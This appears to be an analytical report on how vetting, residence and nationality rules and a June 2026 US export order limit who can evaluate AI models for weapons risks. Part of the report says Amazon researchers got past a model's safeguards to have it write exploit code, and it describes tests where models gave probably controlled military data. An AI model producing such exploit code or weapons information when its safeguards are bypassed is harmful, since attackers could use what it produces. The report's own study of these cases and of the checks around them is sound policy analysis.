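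On its careers page, *Security Checks*, the Home Office asks for three years' residence for the Counter-Terrorist Check, five for SC and ten for DV. The Cabinet Office's 2018 policy gives a range of three to ten years, depending on the level. Both support the virologist advert. AISI's careers page gives two years, which is less than the Cabinet Office expected at any level.

The 2018 policy has since been updated. The Information Commissioner's Office, which rules on freedom of information disputes, cites a version 6.0 from October 2022 in its *Decision notice* (2025). The residence rule has probably survived, since the Home Office's page repeats the 2018 wording almost exactly.

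The Home Office and the Cabinet Office both say that a lack of UK residence is not necessarily a bar to clearance. The residence periods are meant to give vetting officers enough to check, because they rely on British police, credit and Security Service (MI5) records and, at DV, on referees who have known the applicant for a long time. AISI's five-of-the-last-ten rule may be an attempt to turn this discretion into a fixed minimum.

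Employers have similar discretion over the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the identity and employment check that comes before vetting. Under the *Baseline Personnel Security Standard BPSS Policy* (2024), an organisation may take on someone with limited UK residence and manage the risk.

None of this guidance restricts DV to UK nationals. The 2018 policy requires departments to apply the civil service's ordinary nationality rules when they hire, and those rules let a department reserve particular posts for UK nationals. AISI's October 2025 wording doesn't match any published vetting rule, so it was probably either a description of how decision-makers treat foreign applicants or a mistake.

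The department making an appointment also remains responsible for vetting risks, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in April 2026, according to *Public Appointments* (2026), Parallel Parliament's copy of his written answer. He added that the Prime Minister had asked for a rapid review of the vetting process on 20 April. If that review reduces departments' discretion, applicants who fall short of ten years could find it harder to get exceptions.

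### Recent arrivals and returning Britons

A citizenship rule excludes foreigners no matter how long they have lived in the country. A residence rule excludes recent arrivals and Britons who have recently lived abroad, which matters in biology because many scientists do a postdoc overseas. The table applies three versions of the rule to five invented virologists.

| Virologist | UK nationals only | About ten years' residence | Five of the last ten years |
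|---|---|---|---|
| Briton who has never lived abroad | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Briton who returned two years ago after four years in San Diego | Eligible | Too short | Eligible |
| Briton who returned two years ago after seven years in San Diego | Eligible | Too short | Too short |
| Spaniard who arrived twelve years ago and has not naturalised | Excluded | Eligible | Eligible |
| Indian who arrived six years ago | Excluded | Too short | Eligible |

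Under the five-of-ten rule, a Briton who goes abroad for up to five years is eligible as soon as she returns, provided she lived in Britain for the five years before she left. If she stays away for a sixth year, she has only four years of residence in the last ten when she returns, and she does not reach five until she has been home for five years.

Under a strict reading of the ten-year rule, even a one-year postdoc abroad would restart the ten-year count. Vetting officers probably don't apply the rule that strictly, given the word "around" in AISI's advert. Shorter trips still need explaining, because the Cabinet Office's baseline check covers time abroad that adds up to six months or more in the past three years. That could include a virologist's fieldwork during an outbreak.

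A foreign scientist can also meet the residence rule before she can become a citizen. Someone who comes to Britain at 18 and stays for a degree, a doctorate and a postdoc has lived there for ten years by about 28. Vetting officers presumably count the student years, since students also leave police and bank records. But a foreign worker usually needs settlement before applying for citizenship, and student years don't normally count towards settlement through a work visa.

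If *c* is the share of experts who are British citizens, *a* the share of those citizens who have spent too much recent time abroad, and *m* the share of non-citizens who have lived in Britain long enough, then

eligible share = *c* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*) × *m*

A citizenship rule with no residence condition gives *c*. More people qualify under the residence rule whenever long-resident foreigners outnumber Britons who were recently abroad.

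### Refusals and waiting times

UK Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, carries out the checks. Since 2018–19 it has received an average of 164,700 cases a year for the Counter-Terrorist Check and SC, and 17,900 for DV, according to the National Audit Office's *Background to the report*. DV therefore makes up about a tenth of these cases. UKSV, the department concerned or a security unit that departments share then makes the clearance decision.

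Britain publishes much less about vetting results than the United States does. In June 2024 someone asked the Cabinet Office how many people had applied for SC and DV in 2023, how many it had granted or rejected, and why. The Cabinet Office refused, arguing that the numbers would help hostile states estimate how many cleared people there were and how much risk the government tolerates. The requester offered to accept the SC figures alone, but the Cabinet Office would not release those either. In March 2025 the ICO ruled that the refusal was lawful.

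During the ICO's investigation, the Cabinet Office also found that it did not hold the outcomes of some DV cases, because departments do not always tell UKSV what they decided. UKSV's records alone would therefore not give a complete DV refusal rate for 2023.

In April 2026 Jarvis declined to say how many DV applicants had been approved, approved with risk management or refused in 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026). The number approved with risk management matters most for people with foreign ties, since they may otherwise be refused.

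The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which decides clearances in the civil nuclear industry, told 25 people between April 2013 and April 2024 that it intended to deny them Developed Vetting (DV) clearance, according to its *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024). Eight of these cases came in the last twelve months and 17 in the previous ten years. ONR did not give the number of applications, so there is no way to calculate a refusal rate, and a notice of intention is not a final refusal. Nuclear workers may also differ from virologists in their foreign ties.

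Vetting can also end in conditional approval. *DV*, the government's guidance pack for applicants, explains that the decision-maker can grant clearance with restrictions or with "aftercare", usually a review of a particular concern after 18 months to two years. A virologist with parents in China might therefore get DV but be barred from some material, which could limit her usefulness in a job that involves comparing AI models with intelligence reports. *Government security vetting*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that there are no set criteria for passing and that the government doesn't regularly collect data on the diversity of clearance holders. Even an overall refusal rate would therefore be little help in judging how naturalised or foreign scientists do.

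A rejected job applicant also has fewer rights than an American contractor. Under the Cabinet Office's 2018 policy, job applicants could not appeal vetting decisions. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a government guide for applicants updated in July 2024, rules out an appeal only if there has been no job offer. A virologist with an offer conditional on clearance might therefore be able to appeal, but the guide does not state this directly.

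Delays were severe in 2022. UKSV met its 95-day target for only 7% of DV cases in April and 54% in November, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). It met its 25-day target for 15% of Counter-Terrorist Check and SC cases in September and 36% in November. DV renewals took an average of 255 days in November, against a target of 200.

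Jarvis told Parliament in December 2025 that UKSV had consistently met its targets since April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). When asked in April 2026 for the longest recent wait, he replied that the government does not disclose detailed performance data (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). The public can't check by how much UKSV exceeds its targets, or whether it has made them easier.

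The targets also exclude the time the department takes to make its own decision. According to ONR, UKSV aims to finish 85% of DV cases within 95 days. ONR then took an average of 38 days to decide in the year to April 2024, compared with 12 days since 2013. A case that took 95 days at UKSV and 38 at ONR would last 133 days, which is about four and a half months if these are calendar days and six months if they are working days. The Institute for Government says DV can take more than six months.

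The expression of interest makes the virologist's appointment conditional on DV, so a recruit could wait several months before starting. AISI can shorten that wait by making the appointment conditional on SC and leaving DV until later.

### An estimate for three fields

The estimate below is the share of doctoral experts living in Britain whom AISI could consider. It covers biosciences, chemistry and computing, because AISI's chemical and biological team also recruits chemists and machine-learning researchers. Its starting values are guesses rather than British statistics.

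In the United States, citizens make up about 77% of doctoral life scientists, 81% of doctoral chemists and 71% of doctoral computer and mathematical scientists. Britain's shares are probably lower, because a smaller country tends to recruit more of its scientists from abroad and because British universities could hire freely from the European Union until the end of 2020. For the middle case, the guess is 12 percentage points below each American share, or 65%, 69% and 59%.

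The Higher Education Statistics Agency records the nationality and subject of academic staff at British universities. Its figures would be a better starting point, but they would leave out scientists in companies and government laboratories.

Suppose that 30% of British scientists spend a few years overseas early in their careers and then work in Britain for thirty years. At any time, a third of those back in Britain will have returned within the last ten years, so the ten-year rule excludes about 10% of British scientists. By the same reasoning, a five-year rule excludes 5% and a two-year rule 2%. If one in five of those who go abroad stays more than five years, the five-of-ten rule excludes only about 1%.

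Suppose that the same proportion of foreign scientists leave Britain or become citizens each year, after an average of seven years there, and that arrivals are steady. The share who have lived in Britain for at least *T* years is then e^(−*T*/7), or 75% for two years, 49% for five and 24% for ten. If arrivals have surged recently, the true shares are lower.

The next table shows how many of every 100 experts each version of the rule lets in, before any vetting.

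| Rule | Biosciences | Chemistry | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nationals with about ten years' residence | 59 | 62 | 53 |
| UK nationals, whatever their residence | 65 | 69 | 59 |
| Any nationality, about ten years' residence | 67 | 70 | 63 |
| Any nationality, five years' residence | 79 | 81 | 76 |
| Any nationality, five of the last ten years | 81 | 83 | 78 |
| Any nationality, two years' residence | 90 | 91 | 89 |

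A ten-year residence rule lets in 67 bioscientists, and a citizens-only rule lets in 65. But the 67 include about eight foreigners, and the residence rule excludes six or seven Britons who would meet the citizenship rule.

AISI's older posts required both UK nationality and DV, so the first row is the fairest comparison for the virologist advert. Opening the post to other nationalities raises the number of eligible bioscientists from 59 to 67, or about 14%. Replacing the ten-year residence rule with the five-of-ten rule would add another 22%, so AISI's residence wording matters more than whether it requires UK nationality.

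### Adding the vetting decision

Without British pass rates, the estimate uses the American range for citizens, 80% to 96% with a middle value of 89%. The range has to be much wider for foreigners who have lived in Britain long enough. Few or none of them would pass if DV really is "largely restricted to UK nationals", but perhaps 80% would if decision-makers treat them much like naturalised citizens.

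| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, compared with the American share | 24 points lower | 12 points lower | The same |
| Citizens excluded by recent time abroad | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Non-citizens with ten years' residence | 8% | 24% | 37% |
| Eligible citizens who would pass DV | 80% | 89% | 96% |
| Eligible non-citizens who would pass DV | None | 50% | 80% |

Under the ten-year rule, these assumptions give the following numbers of clearable people in every 100 experts.

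| Field | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosciences | 34 | 56 | 77 |
| Chemistry | 36 | 59 | 79 |
| Computing | 30 | 52 | 73 |

The pass rate for non-citizens has the least evidence behind it. The government doesn't publish DV outcomes for any group, and AISI's adverts suggest different answers. Raising that rate from zero to 80% increases the middle figure for biosciences from 52 to 59, or from 57 to 71 under the five-of-ten rule, which lets in twice as many non-citizens.

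The share of citizens has a larger effect under the ten-year rule. In biosciences, raising the share from 53% to 77% increases the middle figure from 48 to 64. Better evidence on this share would be easier to get, because universities know their employees' nationalities.

### How many virologists

Turning the percentages into a number of people requires a guess about the size of the field. The earlier American estimate was that about 2,860 people have virology doctorates and 55% of them still do relevant work, which makes about 1,570 virologists. Britain has about a fifth of America's population but probably trains more doctoral scientists per head, so its field might be 20% to 40% as large. That would be 310 to 630 virologists, with 470 as the middle figure.

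Multiplying by the shares for biosciences leaves about 260 virologists who could get DV under the ten-year rule, with a range of 110 to 480. That range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the American figure.

The post is open to people with doctorates in microbiology and other related fields, so the virology figure is too low. In the American estimate, microbiology and immunology together were about twelve times the size of virology. The same ratio would give about 3,300 clearable people in Britain, with a range of 1,300 to 6,000.

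AISI also requires experience in assessing the misuse of biology. If between 2% and 10% of the 3,300 have it, about 70 to 330 people could take the job. That is more than the 8 to 100 estimated for CAISI's lead biologist, despite Britain's smaller scientific workforce, because AISI will sponsor an uncleared candidate and doesn't require a year's experience evaluating AI models.

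## Company staff and the June 2026 export order

CAISI and AISI set nationality conditions for the people they hire. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a nationality condition on Anthropic, the private company that makes the Claude models. The order covered Anthropic's own evaluators as well as its customers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An unnamed official said the administration pressed Anthropic to pause the release and the company declined, according to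 RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), which relays NBC News.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports his stated concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

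Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply but disagreed, because it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass and other public models could find the same minor flaws.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

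Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing his department's new evaluation of the diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The order had kept Anthropic's foreign staff from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for 18, while the company was repairing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic did not explain in either statement how its evaluators divided the repair work.

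### Who counted as foreign

Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national". HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* referred to "non-citizen Anthropic employees", which would include green-card holders. But Lutnick's letter used the regulations' term, "foreign person", and cited their sections on exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reads the letter as using the ordinary definition, under which permanent residents and protected refugees are not foreign persons. That reading is very probably right, since none of the quoted passages gives another definition. The essay's phrase "lawful residents" is a little loose, because people on work visas also live in the country lawfully but still count as foreign persons.

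Such a rule differs from a clearance because nobody examines the individual. A British tester with Developed Vetting could not have kept using Mythos 5, even though an American with large debts and a drug problem could have. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but from 12 June its staff needed a licence as foreign persons. An American working in a company's London office would apparently have needed one too, since the letter also covered sending the models abroad.

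The company must apply for a licence for each foreign employee who needs access. Each application includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The restriction also covers contractors and affiliates, even if they reach the model only through a company's internal software, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A private evaluation firm with no government contract would therefore have had to deny its visa holders access to both models.

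The legal basis for the order is disputed. The Commerce Department has said in three published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. The department could reply that remote access does transfer some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of Claude's answers.

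A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Even if correct, the customer's argument would not free all evaluators from the order, because giving an employee a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, probably does release technology, according to the Harvard essay. Evaluators who only type questions and read answers have a better case.

### When a test may itself be an export

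Export controls could restrict evaluators even without an order like the one in June. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons may release controlled information to the tester.

The Commerce Department controls unpublished information needed to produce certain pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus and ricin, and the State Department controls information about agents modified for military use. Both definitions depend on the content of the information, not on whether a person or a model wrote it. If a Chinese evaluator in San Francisco asks an unreleased model how to produce ricin and gets a good, unpublished answer, her employer may have exported controlled technology to China. The same could happen if an American colleague sent her the test questions or a report of the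 results.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a model's answers contain controlled information, because published facts are exempt and models learn largely from public text. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues, however, that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. An answer given privately to one user is also not "published".

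The same article describes an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, a research organisation where Khawam and Schnabel both work. An expert who used to classify items for the State Department helped assess answers from models by four leading American developers. Every model gave information probably controlled as military technical data in at least one category of weapon or equipment. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to bypass safeguards, so a determined user would probably get more. But they did not build anything to check the answers, and they kept the categories secret, so biology may not have been among them.

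The experiment supports the claim that some tests release controlled information, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and described export controls as a roadblock to safety testing. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, but its request is some evidence that the problem arises in practice.

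If the argument is right, the effect depends on nationality. Certain biological technology can go without a licence to citizens of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. State Department rules are stricter, because their exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia leave out biological agents. A licence can take a month or more, and companies often finish their tests within weeks, so it is easiest to use only US citizens and permanent residents. A company that plans ahead can instead seek an authorisation that lasts several years, which both departments can issue.

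### What a company would lose

No leading AI company publishes the nationality of its staff. NCSES's figures for new graduates are the best official starting point.

| Field of doctorate, 2024 | Recipients | Temporary visa holders | Citizens and permanent residents | Visa share of those reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 295 | 190 | 97 | 66% |
| Data mining and machine learning | 220 | 155 | 58 | 73% |
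| Data science and analytics | 112 | 48 | 60 | 44% |
| All three | 627 | 393 | 215 | 65% |

Eight of the artificial intelligence graduates didn't report their status, so the true visa share in that field is between 64% and 67%.

A rule like the June order would remove fewer than two-thirds of a company's researchers. As in the other fields, many visa graduates leave or get green cards. A green card alone takes someone out of the foreign-person category, and staff who graduated in 2016 have had ten years to get one. Many employees also have degrees in other subjects or no doctorate.

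The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. This figure is also hard to use because it includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad.

A rough estimate for researchers can start from the graduates. Let *v* be the share who graduate on visas, *s* the share of those who stay in the country, *g* the years from doctorate to green card, and *N* the number of recent graduating classes from which a company draws its staff. If the classes are of equal size, the share who are foreign persons is

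*v* × *s* × (*g* / *N*) ÷ (1 − *v* + *v* × *s*)

With *v* = 0.66, a five-year stay rate for computing of 0.79, ten classes and a five-year wait, 30% of the graduates still in the country would not yet qualify. The share is 18% with a three-year wait and 48% with an eight-year wait. If the rule admitted only citizens and naturalisation took ten years, the share would be 61%, because none of the visa graduates in those ten classes would have qualified.

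Evaluation teams also include engineers and scientists from other fields. The next table uses an assumed mix of half machine-learning researchers, a quarter software engineers, and a quarter specialists in biology, chemistry or security.

| Part of the team | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 18% | 30% | 48% |
| Software engineers | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Biology, chemistry and security specialists | 5% | 10% | 20% |
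| Whole team | 12% | 20% | 32% |

Nationally, 24% of foreign-born workers are on temporary visas. The range for engineers comes from multiplying that figure by the foreign-born shares given earlier for science and engineering workers with bachelor's degrees and computing workers with master's degrees. For specialists, 5% is the share on temporary visas among life scientists with American doctorates, 10% is the share among all science and engineering workers with doctorates, and 20% is a guess that allows for recent recruits from abroad.

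Under the rule, a team of 50 would therefore lose about 10 people, with a range of 6 to 16. In the middle case, about three-quarters of those 10 would be machine-learning researchers, so the team would lose more people who build the tests than people who judge the biology.

The wait for a green card is the weakest input. Raising it from three years to eight, with the other inputs at their middle values, raises the whole-team figure from 14% to 29%. The estimate is probably a little low because it leaves out machine-learning researchers whom companies recruit from foreign universities. It doesn't cover staff in offices abroad.

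Mentat's anonymous article *Export controls, turned inward* claims, without giving a source, that about a third of Anthropic's employees are not US citizens. If that were true, and those noncitizens were split between green cards and visas in the national proportion, about 18% of employees would be foreign persons. That figure is close to the middle estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the claim can't be traced.

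### The case for strict rules

Officials who supported the order pointed to what the models could do. Mythos 5 can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, and the Amazon report suggested that outsiders might get past the safeguards on its public version. An official told NBC News that the models had to stay restricted until the government's national security systems were adequately hardened, which could take several weeks. According to Axios, the administration also says that Anthropic failed to take the Amazon report seriously.

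Mayer Brown criticizes the order's reach but accepts that the department's finding of risk has a factual basis in the public record. Anthropic's tests weaken the case for this particular order, because the company found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. The tests don't remove the concern about Mythos 5 itself, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

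Others argue that foreign staff are themselves a security risk. The 2025 Cipher Brief opinion piece *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage* contends that China in particular exploits American indecision, and that ordinary screening can't handle the thousands of foreign researchers in national laboratories and associated universities. The piece is about government-funded research rather than AI companies, and it proposes using AI to speed up vetting.

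Before June, officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of the 2 June executive order, according to The Information, as cited by Just Security. The 12 June letter imposed such a bar at one company, perhaps unintentionally. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the export order covered foreign nationals mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

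### Vetting company staff

A week before the letter, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting." This help does not give anyone a clearance.

Just Security proposes that companies use this help to match each employee's checks to their level of access. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who run weapons-related or cyber evaluations, or who use unreleased models, would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face a review modelled on the thirteen clearance guidelines. Under this scheme, a British evaluator with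 no troubling contacts could keep working, whereas the June order excluded her.

California law complicates such checks. An employer that commissions an investigative report on a job applicant must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. If the government did the checking, it could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation.

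Vetting would not remove the need for export licences, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose exemptions for approved organisations that test for biological risk. The exemptions would cover only staff from low-risk countries and would require screening, record-keeping and audits.

Chinese nationals would remain the hardest case because the State Department's policy is to deny them licences for military technical data. Just Security therefore expects companies would have to exclude them from work designed to draw weapons information from a model, but not from the model altogether. Roughly two in five of the foreign science and engineering graduates who stay in the United States are Chinese. If the same is true of the foreign persons in the middle estimate, about 8% of an evaluation team would be barred from weapons tests, compared with 20% under a rule like the June order.

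## How many evaluators are needed

Governments employ few people to do weapons-relevant AI assessment. The AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team had around 20 members, including machine-learning engineers, biologists, chemists and officials, according to *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio- Level 6 Low*, an advertisement for a co-lead that dates from 2025 or later. The team may have grown since, as the institute told applicants for its virologist post in August 2026 that the team would "hugely scale" its evaluations and research over the next twelve months.

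CAISI, the American centre, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. To estimate roughly how many people that could employ, I assume that all staff earn within the lead biologist's salary range, $121,785 to $197,200, and that benefits add 35%. The centre could then employ 38 to 61 people if it spent everything on staff, or 19 to 30 if half the money went on computing, contractors and other costs. Those people have to cover every subject, not only weapons.

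AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. That roughly fits the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Twenty people near the middle of AISI's pay scale would cost about £2.6 million a year including pensions, or 4% of its budget. Twenty people at the middle of the lead biologist's pay range would cost CAISI about $4.3 million, or 43% of its budget, so it could not afford three teams of that size.

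Outside experts are also needed, mostly part-time. ChemBench, the open chemistry benchmark, used 19 specialists for its human comparison. If each of the 600 questions in a benchmark the size of DualChem took four hours to write and two reviewers each spent an hour checking it, the work would take 3,600 hours, or about two working years. Forty chemists could share that at 90 hours each.

The table adds up the posts in both countries. It leaves out intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories.

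| Employer | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, chemistry and biology | 20 | 40 | AISI's figure, then an assumed doubling |
| AISI, cyber | 10 | 40 | Guess |
| CAISSI, all subjects | 20 | 60 | Derived from its budget |
| AI companies | 50 | 150 | Guess of 10 to 30 people at each of five companies |
| Outside experts, as full-time posts | 10 | 40 | 5 to 20 benchmarks a year at two working years each |
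| Total | 110 | 330 | |

The guess for companies affects the total most, but even tripling it would bring the high total to only 630. The earlier middle estimates were 30,000 clearable chemists and 14,000 clearable microbiologists and immunologists in the United States alone. By these numbers there should be no shortage, yet NIST hired for its 2024 and 2026 biology posts under an authority meant for severe shortages of candidates.

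### The case against nationality rules

Some analysts blame rules that shut out foreigners. Their best-known evidence is in *STEM immigration is critical to American national security* (Neufeld, 2022), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Neufeld found that 50% of people with advanced science and engineering degrees in American defence-related industries were foreign-born, compared with 34% in other industries. Among doctorate holders alone, the share is 56%, according to the Association of American Universities article *New Report Says U.S. Needs to Step Up in Global Competition*. Neufeld also cites an industry report in which 82% of defence companies said they had difficulty finding qualified technical workers.

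Neufeld mainly criticises the cap on green cards. He cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that an Indian with an advanced degree who joined one of the main queues in 2020 faced a wait of 195 years. A chemist in that queue can't naturalise unless she finds another route, such as marriage to an American, and without citizenship she can't hold a regular clearance. The immigration system and the clearance rules together exclude her, even though she might pass vetting easily.

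The 56% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures birthplace rather than citizenship. If these foreign-born doctorate holders are citizens at the 57% rate found among US-trained scientists in technical occupations, then 76% of the whole group are citizens. Neufeld also defines defence-related industry very broadly, including software publishing, telecommunications, plastics manufacturing and scientific research services, so the figure can include people whose work is unrelated to defence.

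More importantly, the figure measures how many foreign-born people these industries employ, not how many they turn away. Most jobs in software or plastics need no clearance, so employers can hire green-card and visa holders. The cleared jobs in these industries might have far fewer foreign-born workers, or might be empty for lack of citizens, and the average would look the same. The 82% has a similar weakness, since a firm that pays badly or is in a remote town could give the same answer as one that lost its best applicant over citizenship.

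*Plucking STEMs* (2025), a later paper by the defence industry's trade association, NDIA, and the Institute for Progress, proposes that foreign scientists do unclassified research at university centres that serve the Pentagon while they go through naturalisation. The same idea would suit AI testing, where a visa holder could write unclassified questions for some years and then move to classified comparisons. It would do little to fill posts open now, because citizenship usually comes 8 to 15 years after the doctorate.

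### Budgets, pay and willingness

The other explanation is that enough eligible people exist, but too few want the jobs or the employer can't pay for them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can easily make more money in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to bring talented people in for "tours of duty". FedScoop does not report that he mentioned citizenship or clearance. His remark is an official's judgement, not pay data, and he was answering a question about resources. However, he had no obvious reason to hide an eligibility problem.

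AISI's pay scale also suggests that pay affects recruitment. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, including a base salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level, the allowance adds £70,395 to a base of £74,605, nearly doubling it. A government would be unlikely to do that for posts it could fill at the ordinary rate. AISI also wants the virologist in its London office at least three days a week.

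Pay probably matters less in cyber security, where cleared workers' average pay falls within CAISI's range, so a competent exploit developer at a defence contractor could move without a large pay cut. Kratsios's point applies best to biologists with AI experience, who may have offers from AI companies.

CAISI lost two directors and other staff in 2026, and nationality had little to do with it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that in April the White House pushed out the new director, Collin Burns, within days, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and the administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. By November the centre still had no permanent head, and the Associated Press reported other departures without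 giving a number. Burns's removal may discourage applicants from AI companies, who are the most likely to have the testing experience CAISI asks for.

Vacancies elsewhere may also have causes other than a shortage of qualified people. Delia Ramirez, a Democratic congresswoman and critic of the administration, said its cuts had left some 1,100 positions open at CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, StateScoop reported. If she is right about the cause, most of those posts would be empty even if the agency could hire any qualified person in the world. About 250 recruits were waiting for clearance at CISA in September, so vetting delays could account for at most about a quarter of the vacancies.

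The "severe shortage" behind NIST's direct hiring fits both explanations. An agency would find too few candidates at the salary it offers if citizenship rules excluded most experts, or if most eligible experts preferred to work for companies. A better test would compare the number of qualified applicants per post at AISI before and after it dropped the UK-nationals condition, with pay held the same. A large rise would support the nationality explanation.

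An employer hiring 100 biologists from the 14,000 who could get a clearance needs fewer than 1% of them to say yes, so willingness hardly limits hiring from this pool. If we assume that 5% would take a government post in a given year, 700 would be available. But the lead biologist post, with its clearance and AI conditions, had only 8 to 100 possible applicants. At the same 5%, between zero and five of them would want the job, so it could easily have no willing applicants.

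### People with all three qualifications

The narrow pool is small because a few posts ask for three things at once: knowledge of the subject, experience of testing AI and a current clearance. Each can be fairly common while the combination is very rare. Take an invented field of 10,000 citizens and assume the following:

- 2% have a year's experience of testing AI systems
- 3% hold TS/SCI
- 89% of those without a clearance would pass vetting
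- 10% of any group would take a government job in a given year

Assume also that AI experience and clearance are unrelated, so that 3% of the AI testers are cleared.

| What the employer requires | People who qualify | Likely to take the job this year |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge, with the employer sponsoring a clearance | about 8,900 | about 890 |
| Subject knowledge and a current TS/SCI clearance | 300 | 30 |
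| Subject knowledge and AI testing, with the employer sponsoring a clearance | about 180 | about 18 |
| All three on the day of hiring | 6 | fewer than 1 |

If an agency raised pay enough to double the share of willing people to 20%, it would still have only one likely recruit for the strictest post. If it sponsored the clearance instead, it would have about 18 likely recruits without raising pay. If it hired a cleared biologist and trained her to test AI models, it would have about 30.

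The weakest assumption is that AI experience and clearance are unrelated. People who have tested AI for biological risk may have come from government biodefence, which would make them more likely to be cleared. If 15% of them held TS/SCI, the strictest post would have 30 qualified people and three likely recruits. If most came from universities and AI companies, it could have fewer than six qualified people.

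Nationality rules exclude a larger share of experts with AI skills than of the field as a whole. Suppose the field also has 2,500 non-citizens, and 4% of them have tested AI systems, twice the rate for citizens, because foreign scientists are more common in computational subjects. There would then be 100 non-citizens with both skills, alongside the 200 citizens. A citizens-only rule would exclude a third of the experts with AI experience but only a fifth of the field. The case against nationality rules is therefore strongest for unclassified testing jobs, which need AI skills but no access to secrets.

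An employer can also spread the three qualifications across a team. AISI told virologist applicants that they did not need to be machine-learning researchers but had to be fluent enough to discuss the tests seriously. Engineers without clearance could build and run the test, and a cleared virologist could compare the answers with intelligence. This works less well when the model's answers are themselves sensitive, because the engineers see them too.

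CAISI can bring in people it does not employ. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 call for experts, offers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations as well as federal jobs. The citizens-only rule for civil service appointments would not cover guest researchers or non-profit staff, so non-citizens in those roles could in principle help with unclassified tests, subject to NIST's access rules and export controls.

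### Where new demand could come from

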